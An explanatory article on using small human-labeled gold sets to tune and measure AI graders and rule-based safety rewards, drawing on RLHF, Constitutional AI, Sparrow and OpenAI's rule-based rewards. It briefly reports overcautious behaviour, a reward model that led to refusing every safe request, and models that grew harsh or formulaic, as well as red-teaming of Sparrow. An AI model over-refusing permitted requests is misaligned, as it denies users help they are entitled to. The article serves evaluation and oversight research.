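# Small human-labeled gold sets for calibrating AI graders and rule-based rewards

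## What human-labeled examples do when an AI model does the grading

A gold set is a small collection of AI outputs labeled by trusted people. Developers use it to tune or check a grader, a language model prompted to score or classify another model's outputs. Graders now do much of the rating that people used to do in chatbot training, and the best-documented gold sets behind them hold only a few hundred examples. How much so few labels can help depends on where the grader is used in training and what developers need the labels for.

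### From human raters to an AI grader

The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect human preferences between alternative answers and train a second model, the reward model, to score answers according to those preferences. Finally, the first model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the first model so that its answers score higher. Researchers call the first model the policy model because a policy, in reinforcement learning, is a way of choosing actions.

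People therefore never see most of the answers that RLHF scores. Their judgments reach the policy model only through the reward model, which learns a standard from their choices. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, note that RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of labels or more, and that nobody can feasibly summarize their combined effect. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* adds that a change in safety policy can make existing feedback outdated and require new data. Raters also rely on their own judgment when their instructions are vague. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, found that some of their raters favored answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped a user in another country.

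An AI grader instead takes its standard from a specification, the written rules for how the policy model should behave. A developer can give the grader the whole specification, as some later systems do, or break it into propositions, which are true-or-false statements about one output, such as "the response contains an apology". Under the rules of Mu and colleagues, when a user requests criminal advice, the propositions about a short apology and a refusal should be true, and the one about judgmental language should be false. Developers can then use the grader's judgments to train the policy model in two ways. In Constitutional AI, the grader chose between pairs of responses, and the developers trained a reward model on its choices. In OpenAI's rule-based rewards, the developers combine the grader's judgments of the propositions into a weighted score, which they add to the reward during reinforcement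 learning.

Developers can now change the standard by editing a text, which is much cheaper than collecting labels again. But people may no longer read any of the outputs that teach the policy model its safety behavior. OpenAI warns that moving safety checks from people to AI can reduce human oversight and amplify the grader's biases, and Bai and colleagues raise a similar concern about releasing systems that people haven't thoroughly observed. With a gold set, developers can still compare a person's verdict on a particular output with the grader's.

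### The grader's right and wrong answers

Comparing the grader's verdict with the human label gives four possible results. Suppose a grader flags unsafe outputs, and 100 of 1,000 outputs are unsafe. The grader correctly classifies 90% of the unsafe outputs and 70% of the safe ones.

| | Grader flags the output | Grader leaves it unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| **People say it is unsafe** | Correct catch: 90 | Miss: 10 |
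| **People say it is safe** | False alarm: 270 | Correct pass: 630 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the grader identifies, here 90 out of 100. Specificity is the share of negative cases that it correctly marks as negative, here 630 out of 900. These rates of 90% and 70% come from a running example in Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, where the grader marks answers correct or incorrect, but the definitions apply to any yes-or-no judgment. A grader that answers twenty propositions has twenty such tables, and "true case" means something different in each. For the proposition about apologies, a true case is an output that contains an apology.

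Combining the two rates into a single accuracy figure can mislead, as the table shows. This grader is right 720 times in 1,000, but a grader that never flagged anything would be right 900 times, with a sensitivity of zero. The two kinds of error also affect training differently. A miss lets an unsafe output keep its reward, so the policy model may learn to produce more like it. A false alarm penalizes an acceptable answer, and enough false alarms are likely to push the policy model towards over-refusal, which means refusing requests that the specification says it should answer.

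### Four uses of a gold set

When human labels serve as training data, an optimizer adjusts a model's parameters so that its outputs fit the labels. The labels in a gold set can serve four other purposes, which place different requirements on the labels.

The first use is tuning the grader's prompt. A developer runs the grader on the labeled examples, reads the ones it got wrong, and rewrites the instructions. OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation for a product feature that the company is now retiring, recommends that customers do this by gathering answers of varying quality with grades from experts, checking that the grader ranks the answers in the same order as the experts, and adding difficult cases as they turn up. The labels don't change any model's parameters and affect the grader only through a person's edits to the prompt. If one label exposes an ambiguous phrase, fixing that phrase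 can change the grader's verdict on a whole class of later outputs, whereas the same label would have little effect on a reward model trained on tens of thousands of them.

Testing a grader prompt on a gold set also reveals mistakes sooner than training a reward model on human labels. When Mu and colleagues trained a comparison model on human safety labels, it refused every safe request in their evaluation set. Only a third of the training examples for safe requests had included a refusal marked as a bad answer, so the reward model had learned to score refusals almost as highly as helpful replies. The safety labels made up 1% of the reward model's data, and the researchers discovered the fault only after a full run of reinforcement learning. They had to add refusals to the data by hand and train again. Running a badly worded grader prompt on the gold set would normally reveal its faults immediately,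 provided the set contained the right kind of example.

Developers can also use gold labels to set thresholds or weights. Many graders return a probability, so developers must choose a cut-off to turn it into a yes or no. A lower cut-off for "unsafe" catches more unsafe outputs but raises more false alarms. Mu and colleagues chose the cut-offs for their evaluations on their gold set. Where several propositions feed one score, developers could use gold labels to set the weight of each, although Mu and colleagues fitted theirs to synthetic comparisons. Setting thresholds or weights with gold labels is a form of training, since it fits numbers to labels. But a threshold is one number and a set of weights perhaps twenty, whereas a reward model has millions or billions of parameters. Developers can fit a threshold or a small set of weights reasonably well with a few hundred labels.

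Unlike labels used for tuning, labels used to measure the grader's accuracy should have had no influence on the grader. A developer who has revised a prompt until the grader handles certain examples correctly learns little from testing it on them again. A fair estimate comes from held-out labels, which the developer sets aside during tuning and uses only to test the finished grader. The same rule applies to training data, since a model should not be tested on the examples it was trained on. The rule is easier to break with a gold set because the examples can influence the grader through the developer's memory of its mistakes, which no training log records.

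The remaining use of human labels is to correct reported results, which changes neither the grader nor the policy model. The grader in the table flags 360 of 1,000 outputs, so a report that relied on it would put the unsafe share at 36% when the true share is 10%. Lee and colleagues use human labels to estimate a grader's sensitivity and specificity, then apply a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 to estimate the true share from the raw one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) asks researchers to state whether a published score is raw or corrected, and how many labels the correction used. Statisticians usually call labels used this way a calibration set. The correction applies only to the total and does not identify which 270 of the 360 flags are wrong, so it cannot fix a reward that training assigns to each output separately.

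In all four uses, the labels are called "gold" because they serve as the standard, not because they have been proven right. Lee and colleagues treat human judgment as the truth and assume that raters have already settled their disagreements. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), which calibrates a grader on human preferences, acknowledges that the result inherits the limitations of those preferences and may fail groups of people who are absent from the labeled data. Training data has the same weakness, but a single wrong label matters more in a small set. For example, if a gold set has twenty unsafe outputs of some kind, one wrong label among them can change the measured sensitivity by about five percentage points.

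### How the labels came to be so few

Three systems from 2022 to 2024 show how developers moved from training graders on human labels to checking graders against them. Later sections cover current practice.

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) trained Sparrow, a DeepMind dialogue agent, on 23 short rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice". They showed a paid participant one rule, asked the participant to lead Sparrow into breaking it, and then asked whether it had. They collected 14,576 dialogues, and people rated each one against one or more rules on a scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow". The researchers reduced the scale to break or follow and discarded the "unsure" ratings. They used 70% of the dialogues to train a rule reward model and the other 30% to test it. The model was a version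 of DeepMind's Chinchilla language model that read a dialogue and answered yes or no to whether Sparrow had followed a given rule. The finished Sparrow broke the targeted rule in 8% of the conversations in which people tried to make it do so.

The question put to Sparrow's rule reward model closely resembles a modern proposition, but the model learned to answer it from human labels. Sparrow's developers also used labels to fine-tune the agent itself, on dialogues that people had rated as good and free of violations. Because the labels were training data, the amount collected for each rule mattered. The rule against claiming feelings or opinions received 4,302 ratings, while the rule against sexual aggression received 284, of which 13%, or about 37, were violations. The researchers had deliberately limited the collection of upsetting material to protect the raters. Sparrow did worst on rules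 with less data, and Glaese and colleagues suggest the shortage as one of several possible causes.

A side experiment in the same work did more to lead toward small gold sets. Participants held 1,078 dialogues with an earlier agent, about half aimed at a specific rule and half at a general rule against harm. Other raters then judged the dialogues against both kinds of rule. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.53 on whether the agent had broken any specific rule and 0.37 on the general rule. The researchers also trained two classifiers on the same 538 dialogues, minus a test portion. The classifier that was given each specific rule ranked a violating dialogue above a compliant one 85% of the time, compared with 77% for one that learned only the label "unsafe". With half the training data, the rule-specific classifier still reached 81%. The test was small,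 but narrow questions seem to have made the human labels more consistent and let a classifier learn from fewer of them.

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published later in 2022, dropped human labels for harmlessness. Instead, a language model read pairs of answers to provocative prompts and chose the better one according to one of 16 written principles, for example which answer was less harmful. Bai and colleagues first tested whether language models could make these choices. They had 221 comparisons from an earlier project, each a conversation with two replies that researchers had ranked for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Models now picked the better reply well over 90% of the time, so the test was too easy to distinguish between them. The researchers therefore wrote 217 harder comparisons, mostly about subtle harms, and included cases where an evasive reply should rank below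 a harmless and helpful one.

The researchers compared language models that had no training for this task with reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. The reward models did better on the combined 438 comparisons. A large language model did nearly as well when it reasoned step by step before choosing, and the trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters, the largest size tested, would match the reward models. The researchers also found that the labeler's stated probabilities on these questions were reasonably well calibrated, meaning that its confidence roughly matched how often it was right. This mattered because training used the probabilities themselves and not just the choices.

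The AI labeler went on to produce 182,831 comparisons, more than 400 for every one in the test. Before training began, the 438 test comparisons showed that the labeler could recognize the better of two replies in conversations chosen by researchers. This was a serious check, but it could not show how the policy model would respond to the resulting reward. Models that trained for too long became harsh, or attached stock reassurances such as "you are valued and cared for" to most of their replies to hostile prompts.

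OpenAI's rule-based rewards followed in 2024, with a grader whose prompts the researchers tuned by hand against 518 labeled completions. Mu and colleagues contrast this with Sparrow's 14,000 or more conversations. OpenAI did need fewer labeled examples, though completions and conversations are different units. The labels also had different uses. Sparrow's had to teach a model what each rule meant, while Anthropic's only tested a model that could already read the principles, and OpenAI's helped researchers word their prompts for such a model. Both Anthropic and OpenAI still relied on large human datasets for helpfulness. Constitutional AI kept 135,296 human comparisons, and the rule-based rewards were added to a reward model that had learned helpfulness from human preferences. In both systems, the small gold set replaced large-scale human labeling only for safety behavior, where developers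 could write down what they wanted.

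## Choosing the examples and labeling them

A developer with the budget for only a few hundred labels has to choose which outputs to label, and that choice limits what the labels can be used to measure. A sample that works well for finding a grader's mistakes often gives a poor estimate of how common those mistakes are.

### Which outputs to label

The simplest method is to draw outputs at random from real use. The sample can then be used to estimate the share of unsafe outputs in all traffic and the grader's error rates in use. But unsafe outputs may be rare. If 1 output in 100 is unsafe, a random sample of 500 will contain about five, too few to tell how often the grader catches them. Finding 50 would take about 5,000 labels. Pernice and Aranguri point out in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* that a harmful behavior that occurs once in a million outputs will rarely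 surface in testing before release but will almost inevitably appear afterwards. A random sample of 500 has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of including an example.

Developers therefore need to include more examples of rare behaviors than ordinary use would produce. They can collect the policy model's responses to provocative prompts, or use a version of the model with less safety training, in which the same behaviors are common. Pernice and Aranguri used such a version to estimate how often a small model, Qwen 3 4B, fails. A version like this could also supply outputs for people to label, although its unsafe outputs may not resemble the policy model's.

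A developer can also write or generate outputs to show each behavior in the specification. Mu and colleagues built their gold set from synthetic completions so that it would cover all their safety categories and propositions. Of the 518 completions, 268 were for requests the model should answer, 132 for requests it should refuse briefly, and 118 for requests that called for a gentler refusal, such as those about self-harm. Developers can use a synthetic set to test whether the grader recognizes a behavior the policy model has not yet produced, but not to estimate how common that behavior is. The grader may also be less accurate on real outputs, because a reply written to sound judgmental is probably easier to recognize than one that is slightly condescending.

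A third option is to label the outputs that several graders disagree on or that one grader is unsure about. This should direct people's attention to difficult cases, but Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, give a reason for caution. They ran five graders from three companies and found the clauses in the grading instructions that caused the most disagreement. A language model then rewrote those clauses after reading outputs on which the graders disagreed. On a set of news summaries, agreement among the graders rose by 0.069 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. Rewriting the same number of randomly chosen clauses led to slightly better agreement with people on all three datasets, though the differences were small enough to be due to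 chance.

Han and Kim's result suggests that disagreement among graders is a weak guide to where graders differ from people. They deliberately used no human labels to choose or rewrite clauses, so having people label the contested outputs could still help. But if all five graders make the same mistake, the output isn't contested, and a developer who labels only contested outputs will miss it. A gold set should therefore include some outputs on which the graders are unanimous and confident.

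OpenAI's LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively) combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models to find high-value data for safety evaluations. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and a logistic classifier converts it into a probability, for example that the text is unsafe. Running these classifiers on a very large pool of outputs takes little compute, and training them takes few labels. Buckmann and Hill, in *Improving text classification*, trained them on tens of examples for 17 sentence classification tasks. A developer could train one on a first batch of labels, use it to find similar outputs, label those and repeat. The word "Recursively" suggests that LASER works in similar rounds.

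A targeted sample gives misleading error rates unless the developer knows how likely each output was to enter it. Suppose a grader flags 300 of 10,000 outputs, and the developer labels a random 150 of the flagged outputs and a random 150 of the others. Each flagged output had a 1 in 2 chance of being labeled, while each of the others had about a 1 in 65 chance.

| | All outputs | Labeled | Unsafe among labeled | Estimated unsafe in all |
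|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 300 | 150 | 90 | 180 |
| **Unflagged** | 9,700 | 150 | 3 | 194 |

The grader caught 90 of the 93 unsafe outputs in the labeled sample, or 97%, but this overstates its sensitivity because the sample underrepresents unflagged outputs. Each labeled output represents about 65 outputs in the unflagged group but only two in the flagged group. With those weights, the grader caught about 180 of 374 unsafe outputs, or 48%, though this estimate is imprecise because it depends heavily on three labels. Developers cannot make this correction for hand-picked examples, since nobody knows how many outputs each one represents. They do best to use hand-picked and contested examples for tuning and samples drawn with known probabilities for measurement.

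### Who should label them

Mu and colleagues labeled all 518 completions themselves. Researchers who wrote the specification know what they meant by it and need little training to label. But they may unknowingly rely on assumptions that the text does not state, and their labels will then reflect those assumptions, while the grader has only the text. When the same people write the rules, the prompts and the labels, nobody independent checks whether the rules make sense.

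Contractors have to rely on written instructions, so their questions and mistakes can reveal what the instructions leave out. Contractors can also fill the gaps with their own assumptions, as OpenAI's raters did with the US suicide hotline number. Comparing raters with each other might not have exposed this problem, because a second rater who also assumed the user was American would have agreed with the first.

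Experts with local knowledge can catch this kind of error. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 consultations for use in Japan from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of medical conversations with physician-written grading criteria. For one case about severe chest pain, the original criteria required responses to give Brazilian emergency numbers. When the researchers only translated the criteria into Japanese, none of 54 AI responses met that requirement. Forty-eight of the same responses met it after the researchers replaced the numbers with Japan's 119. The work was expensive for a small dataset, with about 80 physician-hours budgeted and about 860,000 yen paid to the physicians for revising the criteria and grading responses across 80 cases.

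Some judgments don't need an expert, and members of the public may be better than a researcher at judging whether a refusal sounds condescending, since they are the people who will read it. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), an evaluation of Russian-speaking models, gave some subjective criteria to crowd workers and those that needed specialized knowledge to expert panels. Its annotators first had to pass an exam, for which supervisors in each field provided tasks and reference answers with comments. An exam is useful because practice alone may not make annotators accurate. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) grew more familiar with their criteria over two rounds but did not necessarily become more accurate. They often confused one criterion with another, and sometimes valued length and apparent effort over factual accuracy.

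### When labelers disagree

If only one person labels each output, the developer cannot tell which labels another competent person would dispute. In independent double labeling, two people judge the same output without seeing each other's answers. Hisada and colleagues asked two physicians whether an AI response met each criterion, and the physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 items.

Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Two people who each answered "met" at random half the time would agree on about half of the items. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

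kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

About half of the labels in this gold set were "met", so chance agreement was about 0.5. Kappa was therefore (0.756 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.512, which means the physicians' agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect.

Kappa can be close to zero despite high raw agreement when one label is much more common than the other. The same physicians also reviewed whether each criterion was sound, and both gave the same answer for 93.7% of the criteria. But they approved criteria about 97% of the time, and two people who approved that often at random would agree on about 93.6%, so kappa was close to zero. Raw agreement was high because the reviewers rarely objected to any criterion, and they almost never objected to the same one. Safety labels are often just as lopsided, because most outputs are safe. A developer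 who reports agreement on safety labels should therefore say how often both labelers identified the same outputs as unsafe.

The usual next step is adjudication, in which a third person or a group decides the disputed labels. Hisada and colleagues had a group centered on physician co-authors do this, which produced 997 final labels. They compared nine AI grader configurations with those labels using balanced F1, an accuracy score that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met". The best configuration scored 0.851, and all nine scored above 0.756, the physicians' score against each other.

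The two figures use different standards, so they don't show that the graders outperformed the physicians. Measured against the same adjudicated labels, the physicians' original judgments scored 0.858 and 0.898, slightly above the best grader. But that comparison favors the physicians, because the adjudicators started from their judgments. A fair comparison would need new labels from physicians who had no part in setting the standard.

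Replacing the labelers may do little to reduce disagreement. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians, who disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Differences in how strict individual physicians were accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in labels, and removing seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Most of the variation was specific to the case. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a conversation lacked context or contained ambiguous wording, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Before labeling begins, developers can supply missing context, such as the country of a user who mentions self-harm. The gain would probably be modest, because missing context and ambiguous wording together explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

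People will still disagree about some outputs after they have better context and clearer rules. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research that treats these disagreements as information to model rather than errors to remove. For a gold set, this means storing every person's label and reporting the grader's accuracy separately on unanimous and disputed outputs. Dropping the disputed outputs makes the test easier. Han and Kim, for example, compared their graders with the majority judgment of physicians on HealthBench and excluded ties. HealthBench averages just over two judgments per case, so almost every disagreement is a tie, and the comparison covered mostly cases where the physicians agreed.

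Adjudication is still the better choice when the specification should determine the label. A grader used in training has to give each output some reward, and if people who understand a safety rule keep disagreeing about the same kind of output, the rule is probably incomplete. The developer should then decide what the rule requires, write that down, and correct the label.

### When the criteria change during labeling

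Labelers may also disagree with their own earlier judgments. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed nine practitioners using EvalGen, a tool that builds graders while its user marks outputs as good or bad. The practitioners worked with 100 outputs from a model that extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from tweets. They needed criteria to grade the outputs but changed those criteria as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift.

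The drift took two forms, and five of the nine participants showed both. Participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how often the model did this, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Some participants went back and changed earlier grades. One participant, however, twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with previous grades, without believing it was bad, so consistent labels can hide a change of mind.

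Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have let the criteria settle, because participants were adapting their criteria to the particular outputs they saw. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found similar changes among domain experts and lay users, who were more likely to add criteria about formatting and readability after seeing outputs. The study raises the question of whether such changes improve the criteria or overfit them to the examples at hand. In *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024), some practitioners made their criteria more precise while others broadened them. *RubricCraft* (2026) restated the finding that some criteria exist only relative to the outputs people have seen.

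Both explanations are plausible, and the difference matters for safety. A labeler who notices that the hotline rule omits the user's country has found a real gap, but one who relaxes a rule because the model keeps breaking it has lowered the standard to fit the model's behavior. Developers can tell the two apart by requiring a written reason for every change to the specification and having someone other than the labeler approve it. They should also relabel the earliest outputs once the rules are stable, since those labels are likely to follow an older version. One EvalGen participant recommended that everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria, which would take little effort and let some of the drift happen before the criteria are set.

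### Splitting the labels

Developers should not measure a grader's accuracy on the same labels they used to tune or choose it. Mu and colleagues reported an average accuracy of 93.6% for their largest grader on the same 518 completions they had used to tune its prompts, so its accuracy on new outputs may be lower. In a milder case, Hisada and colleagues used the 997 adjudicated labels to choose their main grader from nine candidates, then reported its score on those labels. They fixed the selection rule beforehand, so they could not adjust it to suit the results, but the highest of nine scores is still likely to be partly due to luck.

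Related outputs can also make a split less reliable if they fall on both sides of it. If a developer tunes a grader on one response to a prompt and tests it on another, the test is easier than one on an unfamiliar prompt. Han and Kim avoided this by keeping all the items from one article or conversation on the same side of their split. The same precaution applies to reworded copies of a prompt and to synthetic outputs made from one template.

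For example, a developer might want to check a grader that flags unsafe outputs and have the budget for 500 labels. The developer collects the policy model's responses to a mixture of ordinary, borderline and provocative prompts, then draws 500 at random, with one response per prompt. About 10% of the collected responses are unsafe. Because the prompts are more provocative than usual, that figure does not estimate how often the model is unsafe in ordinary use.

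The developer randomly assigns 300 responses to tuning and sets the other 200 aside unread. Two people independently label the 300, and a third settles their disagreements. If the two agreed only as often as the physicians in JHealthBench-L, the third would have to settle about 73 labels. The developer uses these cases to clarify the specification, relabels any outputs that the changes affect, and tunes the grader.

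The labelers judge the 200 held-out responses only after the specification and the grader are final, and they don't see the grader's verdicts. They find that 20 are unsafe and 180 are safe. If a held-out response shows that a new rule is needed, the developer has to revise the grader and can no longer count that response as an independent test. The 180 safe responses will give a fairly precise estimate of specificity, but the confidence interval for sensitivity will be wide because only 20 responses are unsafe.

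## Tuning the grader's prompts against the labels

OpenAI's rule-based rewards are the best-documented case of tuning a grader's prompts on a gold set. Mu and colleagues published the propositions, gold labels and final prompts, along with the accuracy of graders in four sizes. OpenAI has used these rewards in its safety training since GPT-4 launched.

### From a policy to 21 propositions

Mu and colleagues started with two policies. A content policy sorts users' requests into categories within four areas: erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. A behavior policy then assigns each category a type of response. For example, the model should comply with a request to summarize a news article about a crime, give a brief "hard refusal" to someone who asks for malware, and give a gentler "soft refusal" to someone who asks about methods of self-harm.

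The researchers broke the behavior policy into 21 propositions. Some concern what the response does, such as stating an inability to comply, providing disallowed content or asking for more information, and others its tone, such as threatening or insulting language. The same proposition can count for one response and against another. For example, a soft refusal must encourage the user to seek professional help, while a hard refusal should not. The grader only checks whether the encouragement is there, and separate rules determine how that affects the reward.

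The researchers created the 518 synthetic completions in the gold set by prompting a model to write responses with chosen traits, such as scolding the user in a refusal. They used a model trained only to be helpful because it would also write the unsafe completions. They then marked each proposition true or false for every completion.

The grader was a helpful-only model too. Mu and colleagues found that it labeled disallowed content with higher precision, meaning that more of its flags were correct. For each proposition they wrote a prompt containing a description of the policy, a few worked examples and an instruction to answer only "yes" or "no". A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so the researchers could use the probabilities of the two answers instead of the answer alone. The usual calculation is:

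probability that the proposition is true = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If the grader gives "yes" a probability of 0.72 and "no" a probability of 0.08, the estimate is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08), or 0.9. The reward can reflect how confident the grader is, although a score of 0.9 doesn't guarantee that the grader is right nine times in ten.

The researchers tuned each prompt by hand. They ran it on all the gold examples, read the mistakes, edited the prompt to fix them and ran it again, often several times. Suppose the grader counts "I'm sorry you're going through this" as a short apology, while the labelers reserve that proposition for apologies for being unable to help. The researchers could add a sentence explaining the difference, or an example of each kind. Correcting human raters takes longer. Mu and colleagues describe auditing the raters' work weekly, then giving them new instructions and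 sometimes discarding data.

### Narrow questions and broad ratings

Mu and colleagues observed that language models were more accurate when answering specific questions than when rating a response against a large policy. They published no figures for the comparison, but there is good reason to expect this result. To give a single rating, the grader has to categorize the request, recall which type of response the policy requires, check for each fault and decide how much the faults matter. A mistake at any step can change the rating. Narrow questions also make tuning easier. A developer can trace a wrong answer about an apology to one prompt, but can't tell what went wrong when the grader gives a 4 and a person gave a 6.

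However, high accuracy on each question doesn't guarantee an accurate overall judgment. Fifteen of the propositions apply to hard refusals. If the largest grader's errors on them were independent, its published accuracies imply that it would get all 15 right for only about 37% of outputs. The real figure is probably higher, because errors tend to fall on the same difficult outputs. Many of the errors would also barely affect the reward. But an average accuracy of 93.6% on single propositions is not comparable with the accuracy of a broad rating.

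Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, compared the two approaches on student essays and on AI responses to instructions. They measured how similarly graders and people ranked the items, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. For the responses to instructions, GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.167 when it answered all the yes-or-no questions about a response in one call, where its answers leaned heavily towards "yes". Agreement rose to 0.464 when it answered each question in a separate call, and was higher still, at 0.536, when it gave one overall rating.

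Huynh and colleagues suggest that how they combined the answers may explain this. They scored each response by its share of "yes" answers, which gives trivial and crucial requirements equal weight. On the essays, neither narrow nor overall ratings were consistently better. Their results support asking each question separately, as Mu and colleagues did, but this helps only if the answers are then weighted sensibly.

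Narrow questions seem to help most when the grader has to notice that something is missing. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested graders that compare AI-written clinical notes with transcripts of the consultations, using pairs of notes that differed by one error. Eight grader designs scored the flawed note lower about 79% to 94% of the time when it contained an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it left a fact out. Guessing would give 50%. Rewording the prompts didn't make the graders usable for finding omissions.

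Changing the grader's task improved detection more than any rewording of the prompt did. The grader first listed the facts in the transcript, then checked whether each one appeared in the note. A version that checked each fact separately caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of complete notes. A version that did everything in one call caught 36.9%, with false alarms on 6.2%. Both still missed most of the notes with omissions.

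### What the published accuracies cover

Mu and colleagues tested their prompts on graders of four sizes. Training the three smaller ones took roughly 0.001%, 0.1% and 0.5% of the computing power used to train the largest, which was comparable in size to GPT-4.

| Accuracy on the gold set (%) | Extra small | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Average of all 21 propositions** | 43.8 | 68.1 | 74.8 | 93.6 |
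| **Fully complies** | 37.0 | 61.8 | 64.6 | 82.9 |
| **Additional content** | 91.7 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 88.8 |
| **Disallowed content** | 7.4 | 92.5 | 92.9 | 96.9 |
| **Threatening language** | 2.9 | 97.6 | 97.7 | 99.6 |

The smallest grader's average was worse than guessing. On several propositions it probably gave the same answer almost every time. Its accuracy on threatening language was 2.9%, and the next grader's was 97.6%. These figures add up to about 100%, as they would if one grader always answered "yes" and the other always "no". If so, only about 2.5% of the examples contained threats, and a grader that never detected one would still score about 97.5%. The largest grader's best result, 99.6% on threatening language, is only about two points higher.

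For "additional content" (anything added to a brief refusal), the largest grader scored slightly lower than the smallest. The largest grader may still be more useful, since a grader that always gives the same answer can't distinguish good refusals from bad ones. Mu and colleagues reported only overall accuracy for each proposition, so their table doesn't show how often the grader caught the rarer cases.

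The largest grader did worst on "fully complies", which asks whether the response is "complete and accurate". This combines two judgments, and judging completeness requires noticing omissions. The absolute wording may also make it harder to grade. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that graders interpreted top ratings such as "Entirely accurate" differently from human raters, with some graders using them too rarely and others too often. A developer could try replacing "fully complies" with several questions about what a particular request asks for.

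The researchers split the gold set into 351 training examples and 167 test examples, but the published accuracies appear to cover all 518. For example, the proposition about threatening language applies only to the two types of refusal, which make up 250 examples in the whole set and 95 in the test set. Its accuracy of 99.60% matches 249 correct answers out of 250, while a single mistake on the 95 test examples would give 98.95%. The documentation for OpenAI's *Safety RBR Gold Dataset and Weight Fitting Code* (2024) also states that the researchers used the gold set both to tune the prompts and to calculate the grader's accuracy.

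### Overfitting to the gold set

Some edits to a prompt correct a real misunderstanding and will help with new outputs. Others overfit the tuning examples, either by fixing one unusual case or by raising the score through luck. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) describes overfitting as a gap between a prompt's error rate on the tuning examples and its error rate on unseen data. The developer wants to reduce the error rate on unseen data but can only observe the rate on the tuning examples.

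Luck can produce a sizable gap even if no edit helps. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts on 200 labels, and each prompt would grade 90% of outputs correctly in general. Chance typically moves each score up or down by about two percentage points. If the prompts made independent errors, the best of the 20 would score about 94% on average, and the developer would see a false improvement of four points. Prompts for the same grader share many mistakes, so the actual effect would be smaller. The effect increases with the number of prompts tried and decreases with the number of labels.

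*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) tested prompts edited by an optimizer on general benchmarks, comparing gains on the examples that guided the editing with gains on held-out ones. Across 17 edited prompts, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 percentage points on the examples used for editing and 5.2 points on the held-out ones, so about a third of the apparent gain disappeared. Twelve of the prompts improved accuracy on the examples used for editing, but three of those twelve reduced it on the held-out ones. Very small sets can also hide real differences. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two sets of prompts for checking whether evidence supported claims both got 16 of 24 development examples right, but their accuracies differed by 8.3 percentage points on 120 held-out examples.

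How much overfitting raised Mu and colleagues' 93.6% accuracy can't be determined from the published figures. The effect may be small, because a few rounds of editing by hand are less likely to produce a prompt that scores well by chance than an automated search through many prompts is. Mu and colleagues could have measured the effect by tuning on the 351 training examples alone and reporting accuracy on the other 167.

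Held-out labels lose their value with repeated use. If a developer tests a finished grader on them, finds the score disappointing, edits the prompt and tests again, the developer is now choosing prompts by their held-out scores, even without reading any held-out examples. After many rounds, luck inflates the best held-out score just as it inflates the best tuning score.

Using one set of labels to choose between prompts and another for the final test is safer than using the same labels for both. *Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level* (2026), which tested language models on decisions of Germany's constitutional court, used 20% of its labels to guide an optimizer, another 20% to compare the resulting prompts and 60% for a final test run only once. This split leaves fewer labels for tuning but gives a more reliable final figure. On one benchmark of reasoning tasks, by contrast,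 *SPEAR* (2026) followed an earlier study in using the same examples to guide its optimizer and to report its results.

### Automatic prompt optimization

Software can now do much of the tuning that Mu and colleagues did by hand. A common method, GEPA, runs the grader on a sample of labeled examples and gives its mistakes to a second language model, which proposes a new prompt. The optimizer tests the new prompt, keeps it if it does better, and repeats the process. Other optimizers keep the instructions fixed and search for the best labeled examples to include in the prompt, which is called few-shot selection. Developers must exclude those examples when they measure accuracy, because the prompt already contains the answers.

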